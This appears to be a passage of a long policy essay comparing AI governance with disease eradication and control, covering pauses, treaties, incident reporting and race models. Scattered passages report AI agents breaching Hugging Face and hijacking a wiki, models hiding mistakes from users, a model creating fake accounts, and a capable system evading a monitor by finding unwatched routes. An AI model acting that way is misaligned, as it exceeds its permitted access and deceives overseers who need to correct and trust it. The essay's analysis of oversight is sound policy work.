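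Evidence about AI itself could move the estimate much further. Suppose an AI accident kills many people, and that a capable government would adopt binding rules within a year 60 per cent of the time and an incapable one 10 per cent of the time. The estimate would rise from 48 per cent to about 85 per cent if the government adopted the rules, and fall to about 29 per cent if it did not.

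## Should AI hazards be stopped at source or managed after they spread?

A government willing to adopt binding rules on AI would still have to decide what the rules should achieve. It could try to stop people from creating or releasing dangerous systems, which is prevention at source. Or it could accept that dangerous abilities will spread and try to hold the harm to an acceptable level, which public health officials call control. People who argue for one or the other often have different hazards in mind.

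### Which AI hazards could governments bring to zero?

Dowdle's three indicators of whether a disease can be eradicated also give a rough test for AI hazards. There must be an effective intervention, a practical way to detect the agent, and no reservoir of it beyond officials' reach. The results differ for models that are already public, misuse of models that companies keep on their own servers, and superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks), which nobody has built.

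A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a developer publishes weights and later learns that the model helps people make weapons, the developer can delete its own copy but nobody else's. Police could recognise the file if they found it, but they cannot search every private disk. Built-in safeguards offer little protection, because small teams with the weights can remove them cheaply, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that public models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026).

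Nobody can remove every copy of such weights, but it may be possible to nearly eliminate a particular harm from them. Tetanus bacteria live in soil, yet many countries have eliminated neonatal tetanus by vaccinating mothers and making births cleaner. Similarly, a government could leave the weights in circulation and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders. Even with good advice from an AI, an attacker would then struggle to get the materials.

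A company that runs a model only on its own servers has better tools, since it can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. These tools reduce misuse but are unlikely to end it. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in a million attempts something seriously dangerous. A filter that stops 99 per cent of those 1,000 people lets 10 through. If it also flags one in 10,000 of the others, it obstructs about 100,000 innocent users, including students who ask the same questions about viruses as an attacker would. Attackers it stops can try a rival's model or wait for a publicly released one to become as capable.

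Superintelligence does not exist yet, so governments would only have to stop anyone from building it, much as a country without measles tries to keep the disease out. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count, but research is harder to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that if governments controlled only computing power, AI would still improve through better data and algorithms.

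| Indicator | Dangerous weights already public | Misuse of closed models | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective intervention | None that removes the copies | Refusals, monitoring and bans, all imperfect | Limits on training and research, untried at this scale |
| Practical test | Works on a known file, but not on every disk | Partial, because harmful and legitimate requests look alike | Good for large groups of chips, poor for research |
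| Reservoir beyond reach | Private copies | Stolen weights, rival and public models | Secret projects and published know-how |
| Realistic goal | Control, or near zero for a specific harm | Control | Zero, with measures that continue |

Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the disease was eradicated. Governments could not end a ban on superintelligence on the same grounds, because the knowledge of how to build AI would remain. In public health terms, the ban would amount to elimination, which lasts only while control measures continue, so governments would have to maintain it until somebody found a safe way to build such a system.

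Dowdle adds economic and political conditions. A campaign must be a better use of resources than the alternatives, keep its support throughout, and first succeed in a limited area. Recovering published weights doesn't meet these conditions either, because searches of private computers would be extremely intrusive and would still miss copies. Safeguards on closed models meet them fairly easily, since companies can pay for the safeguards and try them on one product at a time. A ban on superintelligence would give up large possible benefits, and a successful trial in one country would prove little if another country kept building. But governments could test the inspections in advance by letting a rival's inspectors count chips in a few data centres.

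### The case for managing the harm

Bernardi and colleagues base their case on the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more and more people, perhaps eventually including individual citizens.

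They base their alternative on a chain of events: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policy for the most advanced AI acts on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the last three, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to spot such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). William Haddon divided road safety measures in much the same way. Bernardi and colleagues see their measures as a complement to controls on AI models.

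In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory accident reports would help whether or not AI is a normal technology. Encouraging public models would help if it is, but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend this only cautiously.

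They reject confining powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a single theft or cheaper training method could undo the policy and leave the public without other defences. Relying on a few models also creates shared weaknesses, like those that let worms spread through the world's many Windows computers in the 2000s.

Computer security gives them some support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free software has long found security flaws at a scale no human could match, and that it became a core tool for defenders. The surge in reported flaws in 2026 also did not raise the share that attackers exploit, which is fairly encouraging.

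Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The incidents of 2026 count against this, because several models broke into outside systems while their developers were still testing them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can keep tracking the frontier, the most capable systems at any time, because those systems need enormous computing clusters. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, is much harder because the cost of reproducing it falls rapidly once somebody has achieved it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

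The delay before an ability spreads is still useful. Toner calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help power companies secure their networks. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. New Zealand used a similar delay well when it held back COVID-19 until most people had been vaccinated.

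An AI buffer may be much shorter than New Zealand's. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan now put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They conclude that resilience is urgent, but a few months is also very little time for a hospital to replace its old computers. They admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience, because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree.

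Extra time does not guarantee preparation either, as Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, points out in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and Barak thinks AI may turn out to be more like climate change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

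### The case for stopping it at source

Managing AI hazards after they spread works only if people can still respond. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted attacks, wars and mass unemployment. They make an exception for a misaligned superintelligence that permanently takes power from people and may kill them all. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a risk that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

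They also argue that societies may be unable to adapt. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, make attack much easier than defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. A superintelligence could invent many technologies, and adaptation would fail if just one were both catastrophic and impossible to defend against.

Toner's case for adaptation is compatible with this because it covers people who misuse AI. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines smarter than people, because nobody has experience with such a threat, and also doubts that it would be enough if AI advanced very quickly.

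Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The training limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, which used about four and five times the limit.

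The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run too small to need approval could match one that was originally large enough to be banned. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They acknowledge that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

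Legislators have proposed bans too. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval for each advanced model. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a similar ban, arguing in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Neither bill is likely to pass, because Sanders faces a Republican-controlled Congress and private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

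A ban also needs a practical test for what it bans. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the American bill covers AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also ban models that try to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. This is a good objection to the wording, since a Claude model created fake accounts in a British test this year. A limit on computing power is much easier to check but a cruder measure of danger.

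Licences that apply only when a company releases a model also do not cover unreleased AI that companies use internally, which Lawfare warns may pose some of the most serious future risks. California covers part of this gap. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

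Even a well-designed pause may become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it had relied heavily on copying the leader and would have less to copy as the gap closed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the same secret effort would take less than six months. That would leave far less time to detect it and respond.

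Shorter notice requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions, but the mechanism matters for the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which could last for decades. Countries that have eliminated measles face a similar problem if vaccination slips, because susceptible people build up unnoticed. A treaty that also limited chip production should extend the time before monitoring becomes too expensive.

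### What each side has to assume

| | Managing the harm works if | Stopping it at source works if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Defences improve before dangerous abilities become cheap | Governments act before anyone builds the system or building it becomes cheap |
| Reversibility | People survive the failures and can repair most of the damage | Governments act before any irreversible failure |
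| Enforcement | Many hospitals, utilities and agencies do routine work reasonably well | A few powerful states can detect and stop every serious violator |

Partial success is much more useful in managing a hazard than in preventing one. A programme that secures 80 per cent of hospitals protects most patients, but a ban that stops 80 per cent of the projects capable of building superintelligence may only delay it. Prevention therefore makes most sense where failure would be permanent and few organisations could cause it. At present, superintelligence fits that description better than fraud or hacking does.

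A country can combine the two approaches, but some measures conflict with each other. Releasing models publicly gives defenders and independent researchers better tools, but it also spreads abilities that no government can take back. Restrictions may prevent an attack but leave the best AI with a small group of officials and companies. Barak worries about that concentration of power and favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks, which would allow time to build stronger defences.

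### Surveillance, investigation and drills

Disease surveillance begins with a list of conditions that doctors must report, and even one mild case of measles counts. AI reporting rules are newer and leave out much more. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

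The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one of the most prominent AI incidents so far, did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A health agency with a similar rule might count deaths but not infections, and so would notice many outbreaks late. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, uses a better definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm.

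Voluntary reports fill part of the gap, but companies choose what to include. OpenAI has published six reports on misbehaving models, including some that hid mistakes from users (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026). The company had kept quiet when its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, which it did not consider a security incident. In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Days later, it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

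Several public databases also collect AI incidents, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the best-known one relies on news reports, so its coverage depends on what journalists choose to report. The largest gap in reporting is probably in public models and agents built with them, because no developer can see what happens on a private machine. Matias and Zhang argue that these models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

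Outbreak investigators usually come from outside the hospital or factory where people fell ill. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI notes that European rules do not require an independent investigation. Companies voluntarily allowed some investigations, but these were narrow and left important questions unanswered.

Outside evaluators now have better access. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups. Both companies still set the terms of access and can remove some information from what the evaluators publish, which a restaurant can't do with a health inspector. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would require independent audits and let the government intervene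 when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

Health agencies also stockpile supplies and rehearse for emergencies. For AI, Chatham House recommends teams of experts who could work across borders, like those the WHO assembles during outbreaks, and exercises in which officials practise making decisions. Governments can also draft treaties in advance. American officials had a text on phasing down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before other governments were ready to agree, so negotiators could move relatively quickly when those governments were ready in 2016.

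Some plans for loss of control exist. OpenAI has a central system for halting jobs, and in October three American agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But Chatham House says that the technical means to intervene do not yet exist at scale, and a switch on one company's servers cannot stop copies elsewhere. Users also need to rehearse for a shutdown, because a hospital that relies on a model must be able to work without it.

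### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Control aims to reduce harm to a "locally acceptable level", and in public health the people exposed have some say in what level is acceptable. Health ministers answer to elected governments, and the committee that advises the American government on vaccines must normally meet in public. Dowdle says that eradication programmes need informed discussion at regional and local levels before leaders commit to them. Practice often falls short of this, and he lists the perception that programmes are "donor driven" among their weaknesses.

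Companies make most of these decisions about advanced AI. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, whereas a water company could not add more lead because a neighbouring supplier had done so.

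California's law requires companies to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no standard for them to meet. Neither document specifies what chance of such a disaster would be acceptable.

Other industries have such limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most an industry may impose on members of the public. A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 1 in 285 a year, or 35 times that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. They may well be right, but the same uncertainty prevents AI companies from showing that the risk is below the limit, and manufacturers of new medicines have to provide evidence of safety themselves.

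Both sides appeal to public consent but disagree about whether developers or governments need it. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a justification that reasonable people can accept before it restricts what people may build. If the public is divided, development would stop under the first rule but continue under the second.

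The public also lacks much of the information it would need to judge. Californians can report catastrophic risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot use records requests to obtain the reports that companies file there, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can see those reports, possibly with parts removed. The office must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

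## Where does the comparison mislead about what intervention can change?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if somebody can keep the risk below it. Experience with disease gives some idea of what governments can achieve, but AI differs from disease in some ways that make intervention look weaker than it is and in others that make it look stronger.

### Somebody has to build frontier AI

As Rohin Shah pointed out, nobody can stop nature from producing new pathogens, but companies decide which AI systems to build. Building frontier AI takes billions of dollars, specialised chips and people who know how to use them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, points out that this depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. The comparison with disease therefore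 understates what prevention can do, at least for systems that nobody has built yet. It fits better for models whose weights are already public, which are hard to contain, like a germ that has escaped.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks rival countries may have more reason to slow down together than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does. People often have that dilemma in mind when they object that rivals would carry on regardless. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. If the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and few prizes would justify that. Each country's best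 choice is then to copy the other, so a slowdown could hold once both sides expected it to, but it would fail if one government thought the risk was imaginary.

### AI need not level off

An epidemic slows even if nobody fights it, because it uses up susceptible people, and the disease may settle at an endemic equilibrium. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow AI, but nothing in AI development works like immunity, and progress may speed itself up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them.

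Suppose an AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 54 months instead of 120. The tenth would take seven weeks, which is less time than most governments needed to react to COVID-19. Anyone who expects AI to level off as measles did will overestimate how late an effective response can come.

The same difference also removes one reason for pessimism about partial measures. Halving the transmission of measles hardly lowers the number of cases, because susceptible people accumulate until infections rise again. If a bank blocks half of the AI-written scam messages sent to its customers, no similar pool of susceptible people builds up. Criminals may respond by sending more messages, but whether they do depends on their costs.

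### Some failures may not repeat

Outbreaks recur, so a health agency that handles one badly can do better next time. An AI system that permanently took control from people would leave them no second attempt. Suppose developers face ten moments at which a mistake would be irreversible, and handle each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. That would be a respectable record for a team of outbreak investigators, but the developers' chance of getting through all ten would be 35 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, they would need to handle each one correctly about 99 per cent of the time. Public health has often recovered from early mistakes, so its history makes intervention against this kind of hazard look more effective than it would be.

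People can still learn from smaller accidents. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How far such lessons apply to large failures depends on whether small and large failures have the same causes, as Shah expects.

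### Nobody profits from measles

Unlike eradicating measles, forgoing advanced AI might mean losing things of value, such as new medicines and a great deal of income. AI's useful and dangerous parts are also hard to separate. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs" among new techniques. The comparison with disease therefore makes the case for intervention look too strong, because it leaves out the people who would lose by it. It also makes elimination look like the obvious goal.

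The industry is not united in opposition, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. By one count, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. A company gives up much less by supporting a future option than by withdrawing a product, and some critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the firms that are already ahead.

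### Pathogens do not plan

A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but it does so by chance and selection, and it behaves the same way whether or not a laboratory is testing it. A capable AI system might work out what its overseers check. Suppose a monitor covers 95 per cent of the routes out of a secure network. It should catch about 95 per cent of accidental leaks if they are spread evenly across the routes, but it may miss every escape by a system that finds the unmonitored 5 per cent.

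Even ordinary software can deceive its operators if people design it to. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, showed engineers normal readings while the machines were breaking down. Success rates from public health therefore overstate how often people would succeed in controlling a system that tries to evade control.

But developers also have tools that doctors don't. They choose how to train a system, and they can copy it, stop it and repeat the same test many times. If researchers learn to shape a system's goals reliably, they may never need to contain it. Anyone who considers only tools borrowed from epidemiology will miss that possibility and underestimate what intervention can do.

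### What a delay is worth

Delay is where the comparison with disease is most useful, provided that people carry over the right part of it. Suppose a new infection with an R0 of 2 reaches a city of one million people, all of them susceptible. If nobody reacts and people mix evenly, the share who eventually catch it, *z*, satisfies this equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

The last term is the share of people who escape infection. For an R0 of 2, *z* is about 0.8. New infections begin to fall once half of the city is immune, but the many people infected at that point go on to infect others, and the total reaches about 797,000.

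| What the city does | People who eventually catch the disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 797,000 |
| Holds infections near zero for a year, then lifts all measures | 797,000, a year later |
| Does the same, but vaccinates 40% of people before lifting them | 188,000 |
| Does the same, but vaccinates 60% of people before lifting them | Very few |
| Slows the epidemic so that it is almost over when half the city is immune | 500,000 |

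The first year looks identical in the second, third and fourth rows. The measures would seem a complete success in all three cases at the end of that year, but those in the second row would seem futile ten years later. The difference depends on whether a vaccine arrived in time, as it did in New Zealand. A temporary measure can also help without a vaccine. If doctors learned during the year to halve the death rate, the city in the second row would have just as many infections but half as many deaths. In the last row, good timing alone prevents almost 300,000 infections.

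A pause in AI development works in much the same way, except that nobody can promise an equivalent of a vaccine. Its value depends on what safety researchers, governments and rivals do in the meantime. One commenter Mowshowitz quotes thought that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months might now be decisive because AI agents have made the best safety researchers much faster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that society has time to prepare.

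A pause does not remove the danger from systems that already exist. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose AI can advance beyond a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. While the best system is above the threshold, a disaster can happen even if both firms have stopped work. If that system is a year's full-speed progress above the threshold, and the threshold rises at half that speed, the firms must stop for two years before the risk is gone.

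### How long should a pause last?

Waiting to launch a superintelligence can also do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. About 2.5 per cent of people then die in each year of waiting. On these assumptions, if launching today carried a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive would depend on how quickly safety research reduced that risk.

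| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

Long waits are most justified when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Anyone calling for a pause therefore needs some estimate of how fast safety research would go during it.

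The top row shows how much these answers depend on Bostrom's values. Few people would accept a 50 per cent risk of human extinction because safety work was slow. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and leaves for later work the view that losing all future generations would make extinction far worse. The potential benefit in his model is also enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it at once would be better than never launching it only if the risk were below 33 per cent. If it offered 1,400 years of life, the limit would be 97 per cent.

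Bostrom's point about timing is more robust. Safety research may go fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system rather than weaker substitutes. A short pause at that stage could help more than a longer one earlier. Pausing too early might even do harm, if people concluded the pause had been pointless and refused to accept another.

### Can better algorithms wear out a pause?

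One reader of *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* expected better algorithms to make limits on computing power ineffective. That reader assumed governments would act very late, when superintelligence required only 10 or 100 times the scale of existing AI. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, they would close a 10-fold gap in about two years and a 100-fold gap in about four. Restrictions on research that halved the pace of improvement would double those times.

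When the limits end, companies could combine the new algorithms with any chips that had accumulated, and AI might advance suddenly. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire, because society would have had no practice with the systems in between. Large measles outbreaks can similarly follow the honeymoon period, the stretch of few cases after a mass vaccination campaign.

This is a serious objection to a pause without a plan, but a pause can still help if it is used for safety research. If that research halved the risk each year, even a two-year pause would lower a 50 per cent risk to 12.5 per cent. The work has to be done before the pause ends, and rivals can shorten the time available. Carlsmith notes that a company that slows down by itself has only as much time as its lead over the next competitor.

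### Do safer systems invite more risk?

People may use up part of a safety gain by taking more risk. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that populations keep to a target level of risk, and so behave more dangerously when they are better protected. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. The effect seems to be small on the roads.

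The offset could be much larger for AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes any given system safer, but it also lets a company outcompete its rivals by building a more powerful system at the same risk, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

A toy model with one company shows how. Let *p* be the performance of its system and *h* the danger that each unit of performance adds, so the risk of disaster is *hp*. If the company avoids a disaster, it earns *p* to the power *a*, where *a* measures how strongly profit rises with performance. If there is a disaster, it earns nothing. The performance that maximises its expected profit gives this risk:

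hp = a/(1 + a)

The risk the company accepts does not depend on *h*, the danger per unit of performance. If *a* is 1/9, the company accepts a 10 per cent risk however good its safety methods are. When a breakthrough halves *h*, the company doubles performance and the risk stays the same.

| Situation | Performance | Risk of disaster | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 100 | 10% | – |
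| The company keeps performance the same | 100 | 5% | None |
| Technical limits stop performance at 150 | 150 | 7.5% | Half |
| Nothing limits performance | 200 | 10% | All |

The offset is also partial if extra performance becomes less and less profitable. If *a* fell from 0.11 to 0.08 as performance rose, the company would reduce its risk from 10 to about 7.4 per cent.

Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies are reckless. A company that cares little about safety already builds the most powerful system that technical limits allow, so it cannot respond to a safety breakthrough by going further, and the risk falls by the full amount. A fairly careful company can respond by building a more powerful system, so small safety improvements may not reduce the risk at all and only large ones are sure to help. A breakthrough could even increase the total risk,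 but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

Some kinds of safety work avoid this problem. In the same model, methods that work only on less powerful systems reduce the risk, because they give companies no reason to build more powerful ones. Improving only the leading company's safety can also help. A regulator could produce a similar effect by limiting what companies may deploy until they show it is safe. Even when the offset is complete, the public still gets more useful AI at the same risk, much as better ventilation let people see more of their friends at the same R.

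### What makes companies race?

Safety research changes how dangerous a race is, but it may leave the reasons for racing in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides these reasons into three: firms care less about the distant future, they ignore harm to others, and they want to win the contest. A liability law could make firms take more account of harm to others without making any system technically safer.

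In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a race between states, finds that a state that is behind will hold back from using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or its abilities are limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race where risky moves brought faster progress, and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. The players bore the risk of their own moves, whereas AI companies would share a catastrophe with everyone else and so have less reason to be careful.

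Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, because in their model fear of a shared disaster can restrain both firms without government. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. In the simplest version, keeping pace is better for both if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent. Even then, each might race for fear that the other would. The firms race when the risk is low, either outcome can last when it is intermediate, and perpetual racing cannot last when it is high.

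In this model, safety work gives firms more reason to keep pace with the safety threshold if it raises the threshold faster, but more reason to race if it only makes running ahead of the threshold less dangerous. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. In 2020 people could react to danger because newspapers printed the number of deaths every day, but firms that hide their best systems give their rivals no such signal.

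All of these models assume that companies know the risk they are taking, but AI companies do not. Nobody has measured how much of a safety gain AI companies offset by taking more risk. The models are good evidence that such an offset is possible, but we cannot use them to determine whether it is closer to the small offset seen with seat belts or to a complete one.

### Should people argue from analogies at all?

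Some critics object to AI analogies in general. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and examined how they influence policy. A legislator who thinks of AI as a weapon will favor different laws from one who thinks of it as electricity, often without noticing that the comparison has narrowed the choice. Maas concluded that people should use analogies more carefully rather than give them up, which would hardly be possible.

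In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued against most of the analogies people use to warn about AI. His main complaint was that people choose comparisons selectively and seldom show that the relevant features match. Someone can expect disaster by comparing AI with an invading species, or a loyal companion by comparing it with dogs, which people bred to be friendly. Neither comparison shows how developers' training methods will turn out.

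Bostrom's paper rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and proposes risky surgery for a fatal illness instead. Stopping looks like the obvious choice in roulette, which offers no benefit worth dying for, while going ahead with surgery looks reasonable because the patient is assumed to die without it. That assumption is true of each person alive today but not of humanity as a whole, so the choice between the analogies depends largely on whether the reader thinks of those people or humanity as the patient.

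Other writers defend analogies by assembling many of them. A January 2026 catalogue lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with historical precedents. Its examples of a stronger party taking over include the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. The argument is that these fears extend familiar patterns and are not science fiction.

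The catalogue shows that such things happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they are, because it includes conquests and leaves out cases where a more capable party stayed under control. For example, generals usually obey elected governments that know far less about war. Similarly, an epidemiologist who studied only patients who died would learn how a disease kills, but not what share of patients it kills.

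### Questions for judging a prediction

Predictions about intervention are hard to check because they can change the outcome. Nielsen observes that a sufficiently strong argument for a catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it, and the warning would then look mistaken. Reassurance can also turn out wrong, if people expect a timely response and so never prepare one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that it was no longer enough for policies to make a fast reaction possible later.

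If someone claims that nothing we do will matter, it helps to ask:

- Which outcome would stay the same: the growth rate, the total harm, or the date on which the harm arrives?
- What is supposed to cancel the benefit, and would it cancel all of it?
- Did earlier measures fail because they could not work, or because they were too weak or ended too soon?
- What could researchers or governments finish during a delay?

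If someone claims that we will respond in time, the useful questions are different:

- Who would notice the danger, and how much worse would it get before they acted?
- Would the people who have to act gain by acting alone, or only if their rivals did the same?
- Could society survive the first serious failure and learn from it?
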